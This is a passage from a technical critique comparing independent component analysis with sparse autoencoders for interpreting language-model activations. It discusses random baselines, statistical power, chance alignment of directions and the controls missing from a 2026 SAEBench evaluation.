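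Korznikov and colleagues' claim that the random baselines "match" fully trained SAEs is too strong for their own results. In 30 comparisons across several layers and models, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 for single-entry probing, 20 for causal editing and all 30 for explained variance. With only three seeds per version, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two methods are equal. The results do establish that much of a good score does not require learned directions.

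This makes ICA's probing results at $k = 1$ hard to interpret. The trained SAE and the frozen decoder differ by 2.9 percentage points, less than the 3.5 points that Chanin's analysis requires to distinguish two single runs. A method that matches a trained SAE at $k = 1$ might therefore also match a dictionary of random directions. At $k = 5$, the gap is 5.2 points and the required difference is only 1.2, so matching a trained SAE would be better evidence that ICA's directions are more useful than random ones.

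Korznikov and colleagues suggest that some entries in a very large dictionary will line up with any given property by chance. ICA has far fewer directions, but this only partly reduces chance alignment. By the earlier formula, the closest of 73,728 random directions in Gemma's space has a cosine of about 0.10 with a given target, and the closest of 576 has a cosine of about 0.07.

The randomly rotated basis suggested earlier for the cosine comparison would also be the right control for both tests. Comparing against PCA is not a substitute, because principal components may suit these tasks worse than random axes do.

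Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four SAE types recovered only 7–9% of the features, although they explained 71% of the variance. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%. SAEs are therefore a poor stand-in for the true features, and agreement with them does not prove that a method is right. But ICA could recover at most 3.1% of these features, because it can return at most 100 directions, while even the weaker SAEs recovered more than 200 features.

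### Limits of the 2026 evaluation

Liu and Han designed the ICA procedure, adapted it to SAEBench and chose the layers for the comparison. They trained ICA on text from a general collection rather than from the test datasets, which reduces the risk that they tuned the method to the tests. The developers of the public SAEs built them to reconstruct activations with a large dictionary and did not tune them to the tests, which reward methods that concentrate a topic in a few features. An SAE with a different size or sparsity might have done better.

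Two layers per model are also a small sample. In 2023, scores varied substantially with depth, and ICA did relatively better in later layers. The 2026 comparison included no layers from the first third of a model, where SAEs had their clearest lead. Testing every layer would show whether that lead has disappeared with the new fitting procedure or whether the chosen layers happen to suit ICA.

Neither SAEBench test shows that ICA is useful for steering, which means changing a model's output by adding or removing a direction. TPP edits activations but scores the edits with linear probes, which can lose accuracy even if the model's next words barely change. A steering test would have to evaluate the generated text, including whether the edit made it less fluent or changed unrelated content.

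A test of independent components would also need to include stronger methods than SAEs. Chanin cites studies in which ordinary logistic regression classified texts better than probes built on SAE features, and in which prompting, or adding the difference between two average activations, steered models better than SAEs did. These methods use labelled examples or explicit instructions, so they do not replace a method for finding unknown features. But if the property is already known, matching an SAE is a low standard. Liu and Han agree that future steering work should include strong task-specific baselines.

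The fitted components and the scripts for reproducing the results are public, so other groups can add the missing controls without starting again. The most useful replication would compare several ICA fits per layer with randomly rotated bases and SAEs of the same size on the 113 sae-probes datasets.
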